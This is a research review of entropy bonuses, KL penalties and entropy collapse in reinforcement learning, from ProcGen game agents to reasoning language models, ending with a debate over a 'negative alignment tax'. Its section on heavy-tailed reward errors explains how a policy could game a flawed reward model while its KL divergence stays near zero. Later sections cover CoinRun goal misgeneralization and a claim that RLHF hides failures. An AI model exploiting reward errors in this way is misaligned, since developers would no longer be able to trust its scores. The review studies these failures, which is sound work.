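| Game | Trivial score | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
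| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

In Heist, PPO scored below the trivial level and ExpGen scored well above it, so ExpGen made real progress there and did not just narrow the gap.

Zisselman and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to comparing policy entropy with state entropy. They replaced the exploring network with uniformly random actions, so the agent acted randomly whenever its ensemble disagreed. In Maze, this agent scored 6.2, compared with 5.6 for PPO and 8.2 for ExpGen in the same test. The ensemble and random actions together therefore gave less than a quarter of ExpGen's improvement over PPO.

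A simple example shows why trained exploration works so much better. An agent at the closed end of a corridor ten cells long needs about 100 moves on average to get out if it moves forward or back with equal probability, but only ten if it heads for places it hasn't seen.

ExpGen's settings also show that games differ in how much exploration they need. In Heist, the agent explored unless eight of the ten networks agreed on an action, and in Maze, unless six did. In StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight, CoinRun and Leaper, the threshold was one, which any proposed action meets, so exploration was effectively off. ExpGen's higher score in StarPilot must have another cause, such as the ensemble or differences in training. Zisselman and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each game. The tuning results they report are test scores, so they may have chosen some settings on the test levels, which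 would make the final scores somewhat optimistic.

LEEP's results show that using the same approach to randomness in every game can hurt performance. It beat PPO on only three of the 16 games: Maze, Heist and BigFish. Elsewhere, much of its shortfall came from failing to learn the game at all. In StarPilot, for example, LEEP scored 5.3 on its training levels, compared with 29.0 for PPO. Doubling the training time did not help it in Miner, where its held-out return was 0.8.

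Zisselman and colleagues also tested whether a single agent could replace the ensemble in Maze, training it on a weighted sum of the game reward and the exploration reward. The best version improved on PPO but did worse than ExpGen. Apparently, the agent needed to learn when to explore as well as how. The researchers also warn that exploration during deployment needs safeguards wherever one wrong action could be disastrous.

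### Exploring only during training

An agent can also benefit from exploring in training even if it never acts randomly afterwards. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top-left corner and walks to a goal in the top-right, but in testing it starts in the bottom-left. The shortest training route stays in the top row, so an agent that explores little may not learn what to do from the new start.

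The experiments compared three methods, with 100 runs at each of ten settings. All three learned the training task quickly and acted greedily in the test, so their test scores depended only on what they had learned.

- **Random override.** This agent did worst from the new start, even at its best setting, where it chose 90% of its training actions at random.
- **Entropy bonus.** Policy-gradient agents with bonus weights from 0 to 0.9 did better. The best weight was 0.1, but the exact value made relatively little difference.
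- **Directed exploration.** This agent favored actions it had rarely tried in each state, and it reliably found the best route.

The second result may be due to whole-episode updates rather than the entropy bonus. Policy-gradient agents learn from whole episodes, so they can learn about every state along a successful path from a single trip. When Jiang and colleagues gave another override agent whole-episode updates, it also did better than the original one. The size of the bonus made little difference, which points to the same explanation.

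EDE, a method built for ProcGen, estimates the value of each action with several networks and explores where their estimates differ. It builds on QR-DQN and changes only how the agent explores. Across the 16 games, EDE more than doubled QR-DQN's interquartile mean held-out score. An undirected method that repeats a random action for several steps improved QR-DQN only marginally.

EDE targets only the uncertainty that more experience could remove. When the agent also explored states whose outcomes were inherently unpredictable, its test performance was much worse. An entropy minimum does not distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

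EDE generalized much better than PPO in some games and worse in others. Its held-out return was 22.1 in BigFish, against 3.7 for PPO, and 13.3 in Dodgeball, against 1.6. But it scored only 0.7 in Miner, against 8.4 for PPO, and 3.4 in Maze, against 5.5. Jiang and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty value-based methods like QR-DQN have with long-range planning. In Miner, EDE's training return was only 1.1, so it had hardly learned the game. EDE's settings may also favor BigFish, the only game Jiang and colleagues tuned it on.

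The generalization gap is also misleading on CoinRun. EDE had no gap, scoring 6.6 in training and 6.7 on held-out levels, but PPO did better on the held-out levels, scoring 8.6.

Researchers disagree about why exploration in training helps. In the small grid, the agent could have walked to the test start during training, so exploring taught it directly what to do there. An agent cannot reach a new ProcGen level from a training level, but Jiang and colleagues argue that a network may still treat similar situations in different levels alike. *Explore-Go* (2024) attributes part of the benefit to better representations, meaning that the network learns more useful features from more varied situations. If this is right, developers could get some of the gain by varying the training data, without making the finished agent random.

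### What has followed

Two recent studies address questions similar to that of the 2018 CoinRun experiment, but neither shows how held-out return in ProcGen changes as policy entropy rises. Ashlag and colleagues (2025) compared agents with and without policy entropy, but only in a small grid, and Keshari (2026) trained all the ProcGen agents with the same entropy bonus. The CoinRun experiment is therefore still the most direct evidence.

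The table shows whether performance on new levels improved or worsened in each experiment, and the most likely reason. The reasons are partly inference, since few of these experiments isolated a cause.

| Game | What researchers varied | Effect on new levels | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 500 levels | Entropy bonus or random override | Better | Many routes lead to the coin, and randomness makes a single memorized route less useful. |
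| Mazes of Zhang and colleagues | Sticky actions and random starts | Slightly better, but agents still overfit | Agents returned to memorized routes after small disturbances. |
| Rogue-Gym | Network and regularization; entropy only measured | Higher entropy often went with better scores | L2 regularization may have caused both. |
| 5-by-5 grid | Entropy bonus, with greedy testing | Little difference between settings | Learning from whole episodes mattered more. |
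| ProcGen Maze | Random actions when an ensemble disagrees | Slightly better | Random moves can free a stuck agent, but slowly. |
| ProcGen Maze and Heist | Trained exploration when an ensemble disagrees | Much better | The agent searches systematically when it doesn't know the way. |
| StarPilot, BossFight and Miner | LEEP instead of PPO | Much worse | LEEP failed to learn even the training levels. |
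| BigFish and Dodgeball | EDE instead of PPO | Much better | Exploration exposed the agent to more varied situations, though the learning algorithm also differed. |
| Miner and Maze | EDE instead of PPO | Worse | The underlying value-based method struggles with long-range planning. |

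## Entropy constraints in language-model training

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Here, "held-out" problems are ones left out of the training set, either of the same kind or from another subject. They are a weaker test than a new ProcGen level, because the model may have seen them in pretraining, when it learned from a very large body of text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, note that earlier researchers found substantial contamination of this kind in Qwen-Math models on MATH500, a set of math problems common in this literature.

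### Entropy per token

Researchers usually compute entropy over the possible next tokens at each position, then average over positions and prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats. The average hides large differences between positions, since the next token is nearly certain in the middle of a word and highly uncertain at the start of a sentence. The entropy of a whole response is much larger than the per-token average. At 0.3 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has 300 nats.

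Much of this randomness may only affect wording. A model that gives the same answer in 20 equally likely phrasings has ln 20 = 3.0 nats of entropy over responses but none over answers, much like the ProcGen agent that chooses among three identical leftward moves. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) therefore uses semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A model could meet a minimum on token entropy by varying only its phrasing.

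### How a KL penalty differs from an entropy bonus

Developers often train language models with a KL penalty, usually with the model as it was before reinforcement learning as the reference. At each position, with v standing for a possible next token, the cost is:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σᵥ π(v) ln[ π(v)/π_ref(v) ] = −H(π) − Σᵥ π(v) ln π_ref(v)

Subtracting β times this penalty from the reward adds an entropy bonus of weight β and a term that rewards the model for choosing tokens that the reference model would probably have chosen.

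Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. A model that copies it has a KL divergence of zero from the reference and an entropy of only 0.11 nats. A model that picks evenly among the three has a KL divergence of 1.98 nats and an entropy of 1.10 nats. A strong KL penalty therefore preserves randomness only where the reference was already random, whereas an entropy minimum requires randomness regardless of the reference.

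The KL penalty is the more natural choice for limiting the exploitation of a flawed reward, because it resembles the quantilizer's limit on how far each action's probability can rise above a trusted base. When developers train on human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts human ratings and is most reliable on text similar to its training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes keeping the language model's output near such text as the main purpose of the penalty, and cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

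### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Unlike the quantilizer, which limits every action's probability, a KL penalty limits only an average. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can therefore be useless if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare.

Suppose a reward model overrates a response by more than t points with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 points then occur once in a million responses. If the trained model produces such responses 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08 nats per response. Errors above a million points occur once in a trillion responses. The trained model needs to produce those only once in 100,000 responses for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. With ever more extreme errors, the measured reward can rise without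 limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true quality of the responses stays about the same. An entropy minimum would not prevent this either, because the other 99,999 of every 100,000 responses can be as random as before.

If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, raising the average error by 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. They expect real errors to violate the independence assumption.

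Replacing the KL penalty may not avoid the problem. If a model instead picks at random among responses that score above a threshold, and the errors in those scores are sufficiently heavy-tailed, true quality still falls back to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. Adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target may not help either, because making each exploit more extreme raises the reward without increasing the divergence.

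To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with one of them. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. The researchers also used a search algorithm to find high-scoring inputs. These were so improbable that a policy producing the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and future reward models may differ.

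A bounded reward rules out this failure. The usual reward on checkable tasks is bounded because a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but a model can still exploit a faulty checker.

### Entropy collapse on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on math and coding problems tends to remove randomness from a model's outputs, even when that isn't a training goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of tokens that led to success, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to learn from.

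Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive when this happens. For a small policy-gradient update with learning rate η, the change in entropy is approximately:

H_new − H_old ≈ −η Cov( ln π(a), π(a) A(a) )

A(a) is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than average. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, its entropy is 0.50 nats. If the common token succeeds, training might shift the split to 85–15 and lower entropy to 0.42 nats. If the rare one succeeds, training might shift the split to 75–25 and raise entropy to 0.56 nats. In the experiment, probable responses were better often enough to keep the covariance positive throughout training. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence was better justified.

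They trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy on validation problems, R, closely followed a curve with two fitted constants:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Under the equation, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of choices, falls toward one. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 60, accuracy is 27% at 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero, so a model at 0.1 nats can gain only two more points. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9% in math and 1.2% in coding.

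The curve describes runs in which nobody intervened, and both entropy and accuracy change as training proceeds. It therefore doesn't show that holding entropy at a minimum of 0.5 nats would lower accuracy by 13 points. When Cui and colleagues did control entropy, they found no relationship between its level and performance, though they acknowledge that researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns.

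Entropy collapse may do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning the models' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### Ways to keep entropy up

The standard entropy bonus works poorly in language-model training. Cui and colleagues tried four weights. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other runs. A KL penalty toward the original model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

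*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on two datasets with the same entropy bonus weight. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the dataset contained only math problems, but rose out of control when it contained both math and code. A weight that suits one dataset may therefore not suit another, which is the practical argument for setting an entropy minimum and letting the weight adjust.

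Mistral chose to change the clipping limit instead. PPO and GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion in one round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over ten such rounds, the rare token could reach about 6%. Raising the limit to 28% would let it reach about 12%, so rare but useful steps have more chance to become established. In Mistral's tests, the higher limit maintained entropy on math and let it decline on the mixed data. The published comparison shows entropy during training, not accuracy on new problems, so it establishes that the bonus was unstable but not that it harmed generalization. (Wording mattered too. Telling the model "Be as casual and as long as you want" also raised its entropy.)

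Cui and colleagues found that the higher limit helped early but later became unstable. Their own methods act on the few tokens most responsible for entropy collapse. In one model's first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

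| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with higher clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov scored better than plain GRPO and kept entropy more than ten times as high at the point where GRPO's entropy leveled off. On four benchmarks, the models always took the most probable token, so the gain there did not depend on random sampling at test time. This is good evidence that preserving entropy during training can improve performance on new problems. It is weaker evidence for setting a minimum entropy, because KL-Cov restrained selected updates and did not require a particular entropy level.

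KL-Cov also lacks the safety function of an ordinary KL penalty, which is to keep the model close to where it began. KL-Cov compares the model with the version that produced the latest batch of answers, so the model can drift any distance over many updates.

The finding that ordinary KL penalties hurt also needs qualifying. Mistral dropped the penalty because it mainly hindered training and the model moved far from the reference anyway. But Mistral and Cui and colleagues trained on checkable problems, where the reward contains little error for the penalty to counteract. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites the opposing argument that a KL penalty preserves entropy and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. With a learned reward, the same penalty might prevent a drop in performance.

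### Entropy and tool use

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested something much closer to an entropy minimum. Their model answers questions about the three-dimensional layout of a photograph, and it can zoom in on part of the image before answering. A fixed bonus proved brittle, with large weights producing mixed languages or endless repetition. They therefore made the weight depend on how far entropy H had fallen below a target of 0.9 nats per token:

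weight = 0.03 × max(0.9 − H, 0)

The weight is 0.012 when entropy is 0.5 nats and zero when entropy is 0.9 nats or higher. This rule only adds randomness, unlike a target that pulls entropy both up and down. It doesn't guarantee the minimum, because its effect weakens as entropy approaches the target.

Training started from Mini-o3, a model that could already zoom in, and used 1,200 spatial questions. The main test, 3DSRBench, has 5,250 questions about a different collection of photographs. CV-Bench-3D tests more general depth perception.

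| Training | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Extra reward for using the tool | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Entropy regularization | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Tool banned | 58.1% | not reported |
| Tool banned, entropy regularization | 57.8% | not reported |

Entropy regularization was the only method that improved both scores, but it gave no improvement when the zoom tool was banned. Varied choices probably helped when they gave the model different evidence. With the tool, the regularized model zoomed in on a wider range of places, and its selections for the same question overlapped by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.55 under standard training. Without the tool, more randomness could only vary the text. Similarly, in the games, visiting new places helped more than varying individual moves.

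The benefit also came mostly from early training. Kim and colleagues report runs up to step 100, and when they switched the entropy term off after 60 steps, the model still reached 62.5%. When they left the term on throughout, the model was using the tool in only about 3% of its attempts by the end. Developers could therefore get most of this gain without requiring any randomness from the finished model.

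The improvement in general ability is less certain than the specialized gain. The rise from 77.6% to 78.8% is a difference of about 14 of CV-Bench-3D's 1,200 questions. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model from which Mini-o3 was built, scored 82.9%, so regularization recovered only part of the ability apparently lost through earlier specialization. The 62.9% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the highest score recorded on the comparison benchmark during training. A second experiment, with different tools and questions about medical images, gave the same ranking, with 48.8% for entropy regularization and 46.3% for standard training.

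### Gains from lowering entropy

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead improved accuracy by lowering entropy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, they rewarded models only for low-entropy outputs, without using labeled answers. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9%, compared with 42.1% for GRPO trained on 60,000 labeled math and coding prompts. On two coding benchmarks, the average rose from 22.3% to 27.0%.

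The method works only if the model is usually right when it is confident. It produced smaller gains on Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been weaker at math to begin with, and no improvement on a task that required reasoning about individual people's values.

Answer length is another reason to want low entropy, because mistakes forced by an entropy minimum add up over tokens, as they do over dangerous states in a game. If only one of 100,000 tokens were acceptable at each position, a minimum of 0.02 nats per token would leave only about 37% of 1,000-token answers without an error. The effect is smaller in real text, because many words have substitutes and a model can correct itself.

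However, Chen and colleagues conclude that lower entropy alone is not enough to improve performance. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found meaningful improvements within 10 training steps, but past a certain point further minimization could harm reasoning. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang reports that rewarding entropy alone, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 performance by 27.4%. Agarwal and colleagues note that training on entropy maximization alone eventually collapses.

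If raising and lowering entropy can both improve scores on similar models, the amount of entropy probably isn't what matters most. Brief training in either direction may bring out skills that the model acquired in pretraining. Contamination could explain some of these gains, but probably not all. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in math, logic and coding for a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data.

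### One try and many tries

Whether entropy helps also depends on how many answers the model may give. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model solves 50% and the first solves 30%. With ten attempts and a checker that recognizes a correct answer, the first solves 97% and the second still solves 50%.

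Majority voting is another measure, which counts only the most common of many answers. It needs no checker, but it helps only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. *Magistral* reports both one-try and majority scores for a smaller model on AIME, a math competition with 30 problems a year. The model was trained first on a stronger model's solutions, then with reinforcement learning.

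| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one try | 65.4% | 70.7% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, one try | 55.6% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025, majority of 64 | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on single answers in both years but did not improve the majority vote. The majority-vote score fell by only two problems in 2024, which could be chance. The pattern also did not hold for Mistral's larger model, whose 2024 scores rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on one try and from 43.4% to 90.0% by majority vote.

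Randomness at deployment helped the agent that could keep guessing labels, but it offers little of that benefit to a user who receives one answer and cannot check it. A programmer who can run automatic tests on 20 candidate programs can make much better use of it. An entropy constraint could therefore lower a model's score on a single try and raise its score over many tries.

### Transfer to other subjects, and safety

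Reinforcement learning on one subject can improve another without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Mistral trained a model with 24 billion parameters on math alone, and its score on a coding benchmark rose from 22.7% to 38.3%. Training it on code alone instead raised its score on the AIME 2024 math exam from 32.2% to 49.7%. The larger model, trained only on text, also improved on several tests involving images and did no worse at following instructions. Mistral used the higher clipping limit to maintain entropy but did not repeat these transfer tests at different entropy levels, so the results don't show how much maintaining entropy contributed.

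The larger gap in the evidence concerns safety. Cui and colleagues varied entropy and KL penalties but measured only math and coding performance. Kim and colleagues tested a second benchmark but did not measure safety, and Kwa and colleagues examined reward errors without training models at different penalty strengths. A direct test would train the same model at several entropy or KL settings on a reward with a known flaw, then measure how often the model exploits the flaw and how well it performs in subjects it was not trained on.

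## Whether the gain counts as a negative alignment tax

More randomness has improved agents' performance on new CoinRun levels and language models' performance on some new problems. Calling such a gain a negative alignment tax also implies that developers would have ended up with a less capable agent without the safety measure, and that the measure made the agent safer.

### From a cost to a possible benefit

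Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary, Christiano distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax and reducing it, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align.

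On this view, the best possible outcome is a tax of zero, in which case nobody has a performance reason to deploy an unaligned system. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which researchers at the software company AE Studio posted on LessWrong in September 2024, proposes a better outcome: a negative tax, where an AI system is more capable because of its alignment properties. Companies racing to build powerful AI would then adopt the safety technique out of self-interest. The researchers concede that developers might still have to trade some performance for some safety at the margin, but claim that certain techniques improve the whole range of available tradeoffs.

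The post gives three kinds of examples:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** This method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The post argues that it made GPT-4 both safer and more useful than the untuned base model. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic study in which such training improved the capabilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters paid a tax.
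- **Prosocial systems.** An AI that models other people's minds and gives weight to their interests might be both safer and better at working with them. The post presents this as a hope for future research.
- **Process supervision.** This means rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The post credits it for gains in both capability and resistance to misuse in OpenAI's o1 models.

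A commenter pointed out that OpenAI has not said in its public documentation whether o1 used process supervision, so the last example may not be valid.

### Objections and replies

One objection in the comments is that RLHF improves capabilities only because raters reward helpfulness along with harmlessness. If they rated helpfulness alone, the model would probably be at least as capable, so the safety part still imposes an alignment tax. The AE Studio researchers replied that some techniques can be aimed at either safety or capability, while others, including RLHF, inherently improve both. But the objection concerns the part of the training signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the commercial success of RLHF as a whole doesn't show that this part improves capabilities.

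An entropy bonus seems to belong in the first group. Researchers used it to help agents explore long before anyone proposed it as a safety measure.

Another commenter argued that spending on alignment should be compared with other uses of the same money. If a lab knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, spending the money on alignment is still a positive tax. The researchers answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but a comparison with an unimproved model cannot establish it.

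Others questioned whether RLHF provides safety at all. One critic said it hides alignment failures by teaching models to avoid only actions people can recognize as bad, and that it speeds up AI development by making AI more profitable. The researchers agreed that RLHF is far from a solution but noted that, without it, current models would more readily explain how to make weapons. A related comment was that alignment work could improve capability on average even if safe AI remains much harder to build than dangerous AI.

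The most general objection was that an agent pursuing one goal must do worse at that goal if it also has to serve another. The researchers replied that developers should build other people's interests into the agent's own goal. An entropy minimum instead restricts how the agent may act and leaves its goal unchanged, so the objection applies to it directly.

### What a constraint can and cannot improve

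Let Π be the set of all policies an agent could learn, and let Π_H be the policies that satisfy the entropy minimum. Every policy in Π_H is also in Π, so for any objective J:

max over Π_H of J(π) ≤ max over Π of J(π)

If J is the training return, the constraint cannot improve a perfect optimizer's result. At best, the constraint is slack and changes nothing. A real gain must therefore have one of two sources.

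The gain can come from the difference between training and held-out levels. Suppose one policy earns 10 on training levels and 5 on held-out levels because it has memorized routes, while a more random policy earns 9 and 7. Both policies are available to ordinary training, but it selects the first because its training return is higher. An entropy minimum that rules out the first policy lowers training return by 1 and raises held-out return by 2.

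A gain can also come from imperfect optimization. An agent with too little randomness may settle on a mediocre strategy before trying a better one, as PPO did when it got stuck in front of a wall that soft actor-critic learned to go around. The constraint can then raise even the training return that developers obtain, though not the highest return possible.

In both cases, the constraint corrects a fault in the training process. Developers could correct the same fault for reasons unrelated to safety.

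### A tuned baseline

Suppose developers train agents under four entropy minimums and measure how often each agent solves held-out levels. The numbers are invented and, for simplicity, contain no measurement error.

| Entropy minimum | Held-out success | Change from the untuned run | Cost of the requirement to a developer who tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 70% | none | 0 points |
| 0.6 nats | 78% | +8 points | 0 points |
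| 1.0 nats | 80% | +10 points | 0 points |
| 1.4 nats | 74% | +4 points | 6 points |

If the developers' usual setting is 0.2 nats, a safety rule requiring 1.0 seems to gain 10 points. But a developer who could choose any setting and had tested all four would have picked 1.0 anyway, so the rule gains them nothing. Under a rule requiring at least 0.6 nats, that developer also loses nothing, because they can still use 1.0. Under a rule requiring 1.4 nats, they lose 6 points, even though the result looks like a gain of 4 over the untuned run.

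The subset argument applies to settings as well as policies, because any setting that a safety rule allows was also available without the rule. If the baseline is the best setting that developers could have chosen, the performance tax therefore cannot be negative.

This seems to make a negative tax impossible by definition, but defenders of the idea can reasonably reply that developers don't test every setting. A safety motive may lead them to try more randomness, and the comparison that matters in practice is with the agent they would otherwise have deployed. Suppose that, without the safety rule, a developer has a 30% chance of discovering the 1.0 setting and a 70% chance of staying at 0.2. The expected success rate is then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 70 = 73%. A rule requiring 1.0 nats raises it to 80%, an expected gain of 7 points.

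That gain is real, but it comes from discovering that 1.0 nats works better. Once other developers know this, they can adopt the setting for its performance, and the rule no longer adds anything. The rule can then start to reduce performance. In CoinRun, agents overfit much less when they train on more levels, so there is less overfitting for randomness to correct. If success rates with a larger training set were 97%, 96%, 93% and 88% at the same four minimums, requiring 1.0 nats would lower the success rate by 4 points. A developer bound by the safety rule would have to keep the setting, even though one who had adopted it only for performance would drop it.

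Finding a good entropy minimum also takes work. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts researcher time and computing costs as a development tax, and the extra time before a model is ready as a time-to-deployment tax. An entropy minimum could have a negative performance tax but still impose large development and time-to-deployment taxes. Suppose the search for the best minimum takes 40 training runs, and using those runs to tune dropout and weight penalties instead would have reached 83%. The entropy constraint would then score 3 points lower than that alternative.

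The untuned comparison can show whether this developer's agent improved, but we need the tuned comparison to tell whether safety and performance conflict. The 2018 CoinRun experiment comes closer to the tuned comparison than most because Cobbe and colleagues tried several entropy bonuses and other regularizers, but they did not measure safety.

### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can do very well on held-out levels and still have learned the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its standard position at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place.

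The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin, apparently because they had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a different objective from the one its developers intended. Their formal definition requires low test reward and behavior that looks more like that of a goal-seeking agent than that of an arbitrary, unoptimized policy. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for a policy that moved at random until it crossed its memorized route.

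In further tests of what the CoinRun agents had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The network that estimates future reward had instead learned to give its highest values to positions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference.

The same thing happened in other games. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game that rewarded opening chests, agents trained with few keys and many chests went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

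Ordinary held-out levels would not have revealed any of this, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. In standard CoinRun, an agent whose goal is to reach the coin earns the same return on every level as one whose goal is to go right. A higher held-out return is therefore evidence of greater skill, but not of which goal the agent has.

Even a test with moved coins is easy to misread, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the difference might come simply from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin runs into it on half of the levels it completes. If an entropy constraint raises its completion rate from 70% to 80%,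 it will collect the coin on 40% of levels instead of 35%, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Langosco and colleagues trained with an entropy bonus of 0.01 and did not vary it, so they did not test whether more randomness would help. There is little reason to expect that it would, because the coin is always at the far right of the training levels, however randomly the agent moves, and the agent can pursue either the coin or the far right with the same amount of entropy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

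A gain in general skill might increase the danger. Langosco and colleagues list a training environment diverse enough to produce robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that has only memorized moves fails incompetently in a new environment. They argue that an incompetent agent risks causing accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. An entropy minimum that makes a clumsy agent skilled without correcting its goal therefore improves the performance score but may make the agent less safe.

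An entropy minimum can still count as a safety measure if it serves another purpose, such as making a patrol unpredictable, but held-out return doesn't measure whether it achieves that purpose either.

### A geometric account of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical definition for language models. It treats a model's internal state as a vector and assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in that space. Alignment training shifts the vector by δ, and its length cannot exceed a budget B, which stands for the limit set by a KL penalty. The safety gain ΔS is how far the shift goes in the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is how far it goes in the capability direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest possible safety gain for a given capability change is:

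ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The table works this out for a budget of 1 and two different angles.

| Aim of the training | Safety and capability at 60° | Safety and capability at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| As much safety as possible | +1.00 and +0.50 | +1.00 and −0.50 |
| As much safety as possible with capability unchanged | +0.87 and 0 | +0.87 and 0 |
| As much capability as possible | +0.50 and +1.00 | −0.50 and +1.00 |

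At 60 degrees, training purely for safety also makes the model more capable, so the tax is −0.5 relative to the original model. But as in the tuned-baseline argument, the result depends on the comparison. Using the whole budget to train for capability would have doubled the capability gain, so the tax is +0.5 relative to the best alternative use of the same budget.

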